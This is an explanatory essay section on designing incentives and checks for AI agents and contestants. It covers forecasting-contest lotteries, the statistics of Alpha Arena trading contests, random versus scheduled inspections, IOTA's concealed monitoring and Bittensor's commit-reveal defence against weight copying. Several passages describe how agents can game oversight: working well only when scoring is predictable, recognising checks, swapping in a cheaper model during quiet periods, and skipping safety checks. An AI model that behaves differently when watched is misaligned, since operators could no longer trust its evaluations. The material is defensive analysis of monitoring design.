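The client could demand a deposit that the manager forfeits if the fund collapses. To deter the unskilled manager in this example, the deposit has to be at least $20 million. But a skilled manager who can beat cash by 10% a year could earn $12.2 million by investing that $20 million for five years, the same as the fee. A deposit held in cash therefore removes the skilled manager's reason to take the job too. Letting the manager invest the deposit in the fund wouldn't deter the unskilled manager, whose bets are fair, because the deposit would lose nothing on average and the manager would still collect the fee.

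Foster and Young conclude that no fee contract based only on past returns can attract skilled managers while keeping out imitators. The solution is to look at what the manager holds, which is easier with AI traders than with secretive funds because an operator can record every order. Ordinary success rates can also miss rare disasters. A coding agent that skips a safety check and causes a disaster once in 1,000 tasks has an 82% chance of completing 200 tasks without one, and only an inspection of how it works would distinguish it from a careful agent.

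### Prizes for first place

Prizes that depend on rank reward risk. Suppose ten equally good participants have independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of one point, and only the highest score wins. Each has a 10% chance of winning, but if one doubles its standard deviation, its chance rises to 24%. Even if doing so also lowered its average score by one point, its chance would still be 12%.

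Researchers writing in strategy+business say that the usual way of paying mutual fund managers makes some of them likely to increase their portfolio's risk to improve their chance of a bonus. Metaculus's prizes have a milder effect of this kind because they are proportional to the square of a bot's total score. For a bot with an expected total of 1,000, increasing the standard deviation from 500 to 700 is worth roughly as much as raising the expected total by 10%.

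Forecasters can add risk by exaggerating. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of a forecaster who believes that an event has an 80% chance and faces a rival who will say 90%. If the forecaster honestly says 80%, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, so it believes it has a 20% chance of winning. Saying 95% raises that chance to 80%, because it then wins if the event happens.

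Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict US college basketball games, reasoned this way. Landgraf modelled both the games and competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule can always make honesty strictly best if it picks the winner without any randomness. Their event lottery therefore gives each of $n$ forecasters a chance of winning. If $R_i$ is forecaster $i$'s score under a proper scoring rule between 0 and 1, where higher is better, its chance is

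$$\frac1n + \frac1n\left(R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} R_j\right).$$

As in a market scoring rule, the forecaster can't change the scores subtracted from its own, so honest reporting is its best strategy. When $R$ is one minus the Brier score, the forecaster in the example has a 50.5% chance of winning if it reports 80% and 49.4% if it reports 95%.

Keeping forecasters honest this way leaves most of the result to luck. No forecaster's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 would win at most 2% of the time. Averaging the chances over many events doesn't raise this limit. Witkowski and colleagues get around it by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

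It grows slowly, because each lottery has only one winner. With $n$ forecasters, the number of events required is of order $n\log n/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the winner's accuracy may fall below the best. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, describe an alternative from a 2021 paper by Frongillo and others that needs only about $\log n/\varepsilon^2$. It adds up each forecaster's scores first and then holds one lottery, in which forecaster $i$ wins with probability

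$$\frac{\exp\left(\eta\sum_t R_{it}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\eta\sum_t R_{jt}\right)}.$$

This is an example of regularised selection, which favours high scores but limits how sharply the chance of winning can change with the score. With a large $\eta$, the top scorer almost always wins, which brings back the incentive to exaggerate. With a small $\eta$, one event changes the chance of winning only slightly and almost in proportion to the score, so a proper score remains nearly proper. For independent events and $\eta$ below ⅓, a forecaster's best reports are within $4\eta$ of its real beliefs.

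This doesn't work well in contests of ordinary length. Setting $\eta = 0.01$ keeps reports within four percentage points of the truth. But in a tournament with 173 bots and 300 questions, a bot that outscores every other bot by 0.02 per question would be only 6% more likely to win than each of them. It would need about 26,000 questions to have a 50% chance of winning.

Even more events are needed when the events are related. If each event can depend strongly on a group of up to $b$ events, itself included, Frongillo and colleagues' guarantee requires $b^2$ times as many events. If all the events share one cause, no selection rule can work, however many events there are. Suppose every event has the same probability, which is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. A forecaster who correctly says 50% for every event will nearly always lose to one of two rivals, one who always says 25% and another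 who always says 75%.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding questions to an ordinary contest doesn't always make forecasters report honestly. In its example, one forecaster knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while the others know nothing and say 50%. If the informed forecaster reports honestly, it beats the others only when more than 70% of the events turn out the way it expected. If it says 30% or 70% instead, the threshold falls to 60%. These moderate reports lower its expected score but protect its lead, so it is more likely to win.

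The theorem covers arbitrarily many events, but the incentive to misreport can be very small. With 32 events and rivals who all forecast 50%, the honest forecaster already wins more than 99.9% of the time, so hedging adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of winning.

Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will report roughly honestly if each has a realistic chance of winning and is unsure enough about the outcomes and the other's reports. Changing one forecast then moves the chance of winning almost in proportion to the expected score, much as it does under regularised selection with a small $\eta$. The result fits close contests with a moderate number of questions. With many questions, the better forecaster usually pulls clearly ahead, and the conditions no longer hold. The proof also covers only two contestants, so it gives little reason to expect honesty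 in a tournament with 173 bots. Monroe and colleagues note in the 2025 version of their paper that organisers have rarely adopted either kind of lottery. A sponsor would probably find it hard to explain why the top scorer did not win the prize.

### Live trading contests between AI models

Trading contests combine all these problems, since luck strongly affects the results, participants control their own risk, and the public mainly looks at who came first. The best known is Alpha Arena, which the research company Nof1 launched on 18 October 2025. It gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives with the same instructions and data. Season 1 ended on 3 November.

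According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished first with $12,231 and DeepSeek second with $10,489. The other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money, with Grok fifth and GPT-5 last.

The ranking depended heavily on the date. *Which AI trades crypto best* (2025), an October article that treated the experiment as finished, put DeepSeek and Grok in the top two with gains of more than 14%. Grok later lost more than half its money. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* showed DeepSeek leading with a gain of 46% at another point in the season. By the end, that gain had shrunk to 5%. DeepSeek would have won easily if it could have frozen its account at 46%. Nof1 prevented this by setting a common closing time, but that doesn't make the final ranking more informative than the earlier ones.

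The shorter a contest is, the more skill a trader needs for that skill to be detectable. Over $Y$ years, a trader with an annual Sharpe ratio of $s$ has an average return about $s\sqrt{Y}$ standard errors above cash. To reach the usual significance threshold of 1.96, the trader needs $s = 1.96/\sqrt{Y}$.

| Contest | Length | Annual Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, Season 1 | 16 days | 9.4 |
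| Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 | 9 trading days | 10.4 |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 trading days | 4.4 |

A ratio of 1, which would please most fund managers, takes nearly four years to detect. These figures assume a single trader chosen in advance, and picking the winner afterwards calls for stronger evidence. Qwen's return was 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the six traders, but the best of six equally good traders would typically be about 1.3 above it by luck alone.

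Season 1.5 moved to US shares. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project, dates it from 20 November to 3 December 2025 and lists eight models, including the same versions of Qwen and DeepSeek that had made money in Season 1. 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026) reports that only Grok 4.20 made a profit. Qwen and DeepSeek's earlier success didn't carry over, though two short seasons in different markets can't show that they lack skill.

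Nof1 said in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that Season 1 aimed to reveal the models' trading habits and encourage tests under realistic conditions. It didn't present the season as a precise measurement, and it promised more statistical rigour in future. A short season is better suited to revealing habits than to measuring performance precisely. For example, Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini were more inclined than the others to bet on falling prices, while Claude rarely did.

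Other live tests have drawn bolder conclusions. *When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes that agents based on language models can trade profitably in real time. One of its agents made 3.79% on BioMarin shares with GPT-4.1 as its underlying model but lost 6.89% on the same shares with Claude Sonnet 4. The difference could come from the models or merely from variation between runs.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured how much runs differ by replaying three periods of US stock-market history, which a live contest can't do. Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the 2026 period, the average returns of the best and worst of six models were only 8.7 points apart. If returns are normally distributed across runs, distinguishing two neighbours in such a ranking, about 1.7 points apart,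 would take more than 50 runs of each. Extra runs average out only the model's randomness, because every run in a live contest shares the same market. A model that happens to suit that fortnight will look good in all of its runs.

Much of the remaining difference comes from how much risk each agent takes. In Wang's median run, exposure to the market and to broad styles such as growth stocks accounted for 78% of the return. After Wang removed these effects, the 91 runs lost an average of 2.3% a year. The uncertainty around that average (at the 95% level) stretched from a 4.7% loss to a 0.1% gain, and no single run had a statistically significant gain.

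Counting trades instead of days gives more data, provided the trades aren't all versions of the same bet. Wang compared each of 9,101 purchases and sales with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same sector on the same day. An unskilled run's average decision should rank at the 50th percentile of these random choices, and the agents' runs averaged the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th. If a contest had published only its top few runs, those seven would have looked like skilled traders.

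## Scoring at times the participant cannot predict

Many of the exploits described so far depend on the participant knowing when its work will be scored. For example, an agent may take extra care in the last week before a bonus and put in less effort for the rest of the quarter. An operator can remove this advantage by measuring performance at random times. Spot scores in forecasting have a similar effect because they leave almost no time to wait, but random checks suit work that lasts for months.

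### Why random checks measure the average

Let $a(t)$ be 1 when an agent is working well at time $t$ and 0 when it isn't. Suppose the operator makes $n$ checks between time 0 and time $T$, and picks each moment $t_i$ at random, independently of what the agent does. The expected share of checks that the agent passes is then its average performance over the whole period:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(t_i)\right] = \frac1T\int_0^T a(t)\,dt.$$

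An agent that works well 30% of the time therefore has an expected score of 0.3, no matter when it works well. If it knew when the checks would happen, it could work well only then and score 1.

The standard error of the measured share is $\sqrt{0.3\times 0.7/n}$, which is 0.10 for 20 checks and 0.03 for 200. The agent has about a one in 20 chance of passing at least half of 20 checks, but less than a one in a million chance of passing at least half of 200.

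The agent also mustn't be able to predict the next check from earlier ones. Suppose the operator checks once a week at a random moment. An agent can work well each week until its check and coast until the next week begins. It then works well only half the time on average but always scores 1. To prevent this, the operator can make a check equally likely at every moment, no matter how recently the last one came. This is called a Poisson process. At an average of one check a week, some weeks will have no checks and others will have several. An agent that coasts after the first check of each week will then work well 63% of the time and, in the long run, pass 63% of its checks.

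Rare checks don't necessarily weaken the incentive to work well. Suppose an agent earns \$10 an hour at a perfect score, its pay is proportional to its average over recent checks, and the checks come every ten hours on average. One failure costs \$100 in later pay, so an hour of bad work, with about a one in ten chance of a check, costs \$10 on average. If checks come every 100 hours instead, a failure costs \$1,000 because it stays in the average ten times as long, but the chance of a check in that hour falls to about one in a hundred, so the average cost is still \$10. However, the loss is spread over a longer period, so it deters an impatient agent less.

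### When fixed dates are better

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, compare random and fixed inspections of a firm whose quality is either high or low. Effort makes high quality more likely, but quality responds only gradually, at a rate $\lambda$. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high, and each inspection reveals the truth. If the firm discounts future income at rate $r$ and effort costs $k$ per unit, it will make full effort at every moment only if

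$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-(r+\lambda)\tau}\right] \ge q, \qquad q = \frac{k(r+\lambda)}{\lambda},$$

where $\tau$ is the time until the next inspection. A distant inspection motivates the firm less because the firm is impatient and because today's good quality may not last until then.

Take $r+\lambda = 0.1$ per day and $q = 0.5$. With fixed dates, the incentive is weakest right after an inspection, so the longest workable gap solves $e^{-0.1\tau} = 0.5$, which gives 6.9 days. As the next date approaches, the incentive grows to twice what is needed. With random inspections at a constant rate $m$, the left-hand side is always $m/(m+0.1)$. A rate of 0.1 is enough, or one inspection every ten days on average. Random timing therefore saves about 30% of the inspections, because it never provides more incentive than necessary. Varas and colleagues prove that when inspections matter only for incentives,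 the cheapest policy is a constant rate of

$$m^* = (r+\lambda)\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

An inspector who also wants information has a reason to space inspections out. A random inspection may come the day after the last one, when there is almost nothing new to learn. If the firm would make the effort anyway, periodic reviews are best because they let uncertainty build up between reviews. Varas and colleagues cite, for example, US aviation rules that require certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

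When both incentives and information matter, the best policy is either a fixed date or a mixture. In the mixture, each inspection is followed by a period with no inspections. When that period ends, the inspector either inspects immediately or inspects at the constant rate from then on. The table shows some of the options in the same example, each giving the firm just enough incentive.

| Quiet period | Chance of inspection when it ends | Average gap between inspections |
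|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0 days |
| 3 days | 35% | 9.5 days |
| 5 days | 65% | 8.5 days |
| 6.9 days | 100% | 6.9 days |

A longer quiet period avoids uninformative inspections but requires more inspections overall. If the inspector values information, fixed dates work better when inspections are cheap, because the inspector will want to inspect often enough to keep the firm honest anyway. Expensive inspections or costly effort by the firm make random dates more attractive. In a 2006 model without reputation or repeated inspections, Lazear found nearly the opposite effect of cost, with very expensive monitoring best made predictable. One reason is that a few secret checks spread over many occasions may deter nobody, while announced checks at least ensure good behaviour where they take place.

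The best timing also differs among later models because the inspector's task differs. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) finds that a Poisson process is best when an employer designs both the monitoring and the terms of employment. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that periodic inspections are best when the inspector also wants the agent to report its own violations.

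A quiet period seems risky for AI agents. It works in the inspection model because quality lasts, so a firm that neglects its work today may still have low quality when the inspector comes. But a developer can switch an agent to a cheaper model in seconds and switch back just before the quiet period ends. A constant inspection rate gives the developer no safe time to do this.

The field evidence comes from human workplaces. Varas and colleagues cite a study by Levine and others in which random safety inspections of US companies reduced injury rates by 9.4% compared with companies that had no inspection. This is good evidence that inspections reduce injuries, but it doesn't show that random inspections reduce them more than announced ones do.

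### Concealed monitoring in IOTA

IOTA, a network for training language models that the company Macrocosmos built as a Bittensor subnet, uses concealed checks. It splits a model into layers and assigns each layer to miners, who exchange results over the internet. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes the original scoring scheme, in which a validator picks a miner at random, reruns part of its training and compares the results. Miners don't know when a validator is monitoring them.

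A miner earns points for each backward pass (the calculation that shows how to adjust the model) that it completes successfully while a validator is monitoring it. Points keep their full value for a fixed number of hours, then drop to zero. Pay rises linearly with points. A miner that works 30% of the time can therefore expect about 30% of the points of one that works all the time, and it gains nothing by bunching its work. It also can't raise its total by waiting for bad results to expire, because the scheme adds scores instead of averaging them.

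Luck still affects a miner's total, because the window holds only a limited number of its scores. The expected number is the length of the window divided by the time between the network's full synchronisations, so a ten-hour window with a synchronisation every half hour gives 20 scores. If validators pick miners independently, chance differences in how often they pick a given miner would make its total vary by about 22%. A longer window would reduce this noise, but it would also keep bad miners on the network longer and require longer immunity periods for newcomers.

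Quinque and colleagues used simulations to choose these settings. They predicted that the network would have to synchronise several times an hour to keep the window below ten hours. The simulations tested how stable the scores would be, not whether concealment makes miners behave better. They also write that the linear scheme removes any incentive to game the unmonitored periods, but they infer this from the design, and they describe their results as preliminary.

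Macrocosmos has since changed the scheme. According to its *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, validators now score the output of a miner's forward passes, using several tests such as agreement with other miners on the same layer. Scores count for about a day, and each miner's pay depends on its share of the total score. A training run can also be set to remove the lowest-scoring miners after every round, so a miner with an unlucky set of scores can be removed as well as paid less.

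Neither document reports how miners behave in practice. Macrocosmos could find out by rerunning a random sample of unmonitored work and comparing it with the monitored work, since the original design stores everything miners produce.

### Locking reports before others can see them

With random checks, participants cannot predict when the operator will look. Commit-reveal prevents participants from copying one another, because each submits a locked report that the others cannot read until after the deadline.

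Bittensor introduced commit-reveal because validators were copying one another's work. The network combines their grades of the miners into a consensus, giving more influence to validators with more currency at stake. Validators whose grades are closer to the consensus earn more. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that the grades must be public so that everyone can see that the payments are fair. But a validator can then skip the evaluation, calculate the likely consensus from the public grades and submit that.

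According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers used this method and earned more per unit staked than any honest validator. Honest validators usually disagree with the consensus a little, while copiers can match it almost exactly. Lui and Sun found that validators' rewards correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with their stake, but only at about 0.50 with their closeness to the consensus. To discourage copying, they suggest basing more of the reward on closeness. This would probably backfire wherever the grades are visible, because copiers match the consensus best.

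Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the foundation behind the network, proposes the following procedure:

1. Before the deadline, each validator combines its grades with a random number and publishes a hash of the result, a short code that doesn't reveal the grades.
2. After the deadline, the validator publishes the grades and the random number.
3. The network recalculates the hash and accepts the grades only if it matches. Otherwise, the validator's previous grades stand.

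The random number prevents copiers from recognising the hash when a validator repeats its grades. The third step leaves a small loophole, because a validator can read the others' grades before deciding whether to reveal its own or keep its old ones. Bittensor now also offers time-lock encryption, which closes this loophole by revealing the grades automatically.

### What copiers can still do

Commit-reveal stops validators from copying the current round's grades, but they can still copy the most recently revealed ones. This is a bad strategy only if the miners' performance has changed since. Opentensor's proof that copying is worse than honest work assumes that the right grades change at random each round and that evaluation is cheap. The proof also covers only a single round.

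Opentensor tested the idea on about two days of past grades from 30 subnets, adding an imaginary validator with 5% of the stake that always copied the latest visible consensus. On 20 subnets, the copier's return fell below the median validator's once grades stayed hidden for long enough, between 1.2 and 22.8 hours depending on the subnet. On the other ten, no delay Opentensor tried was long enough.

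Even on the 20 subnets where the delay worked, copying remained attractive. Validators charge an 18% commission to people who delegate stake to them, so delegating would beat copying only if the copier's return fell to 82% of the median, which didn't happen on any of the 30 subnets. The copier also avoids the cost of evaluating miners, which the comparison leaves out. Longer delays also slow the discovery of good new miners.

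Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) adds a second defence, a rule that penalises validators who recognise a miner's improvement late. A validator's reward for supporting a miner builds up as a moving average, and the rule adjusts the speed of that average for each miner. In a small simulation where one miner improved sharply, the rule cut the copier's reward by a quarter after five rounds. When the miner improved only slightly, the rule cut the reward by 6% after five rounds but helped the copier from the eighth.

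On past data, the new rule shortened the delay required on eight subnets, but on some others neither defence was enough. The required delays are also sensitive to the data. On subnet 13, no delay was long enough in the first paper, but six hours of commit-reveal alone was enough in the second, which used about one more day of records.

Bittensor's guide says that commit-reveal makes copying impossible, but also says that nothing can prevent copying if the miners' rankings hardly change. In that case, copied grades stay accurate and do little harm until a miner gets better or worse and too few validators are evaluating miners to notice. Subnet owners can also leave commit-reveal off. When it is on, the network rejects unlocked grades, according to Bittensor's *commit reveal weights enabled*.

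Validators can also share their grades privately before locking them. For future work, Opentensor suggests countering this collusion by occasionally giving validators work whose quality is already known. If one evaluation in 100 is a test and skipping an evaluation saves a dollar, the penalty for failing a test must exceed \$100.

### The cost and precision of random checks

Checks take a lot of computation when the operator has to repeat the work. Under IOTA's original scheme, checking 5% of the training would add roughly 5% to the computation required. Estimating an agent's 80% success rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 checks, so a marketplace with 1,000 such agents would need 250,000.

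Checking every task with the same probability also gives imprecise scores to participants that complete few tasks. At a rate of 2%, an agent that completes 10,000 tasks gets about 200 checks, and one that completes 500 gets about ten. If both succeed 80% of the time, the standard errors are about 3 and 13 points. The operator can check smaller participants more often without biasing their scores if it sets the rates in advance. If it checks an agent more often after a failure, it should give less weight to each check made at the higher rate, or the tasks from that period will count too much toward the score.

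Random checks are also effective only if they look like ordinary work, because a participant that can recognise a check can choose to behave well only during checks.

Random timing also does not prevent best-of-N selection. If ten identical agents each work well 30% of the time and are each checked 20 times, the expected score of the best one is about 0.46.
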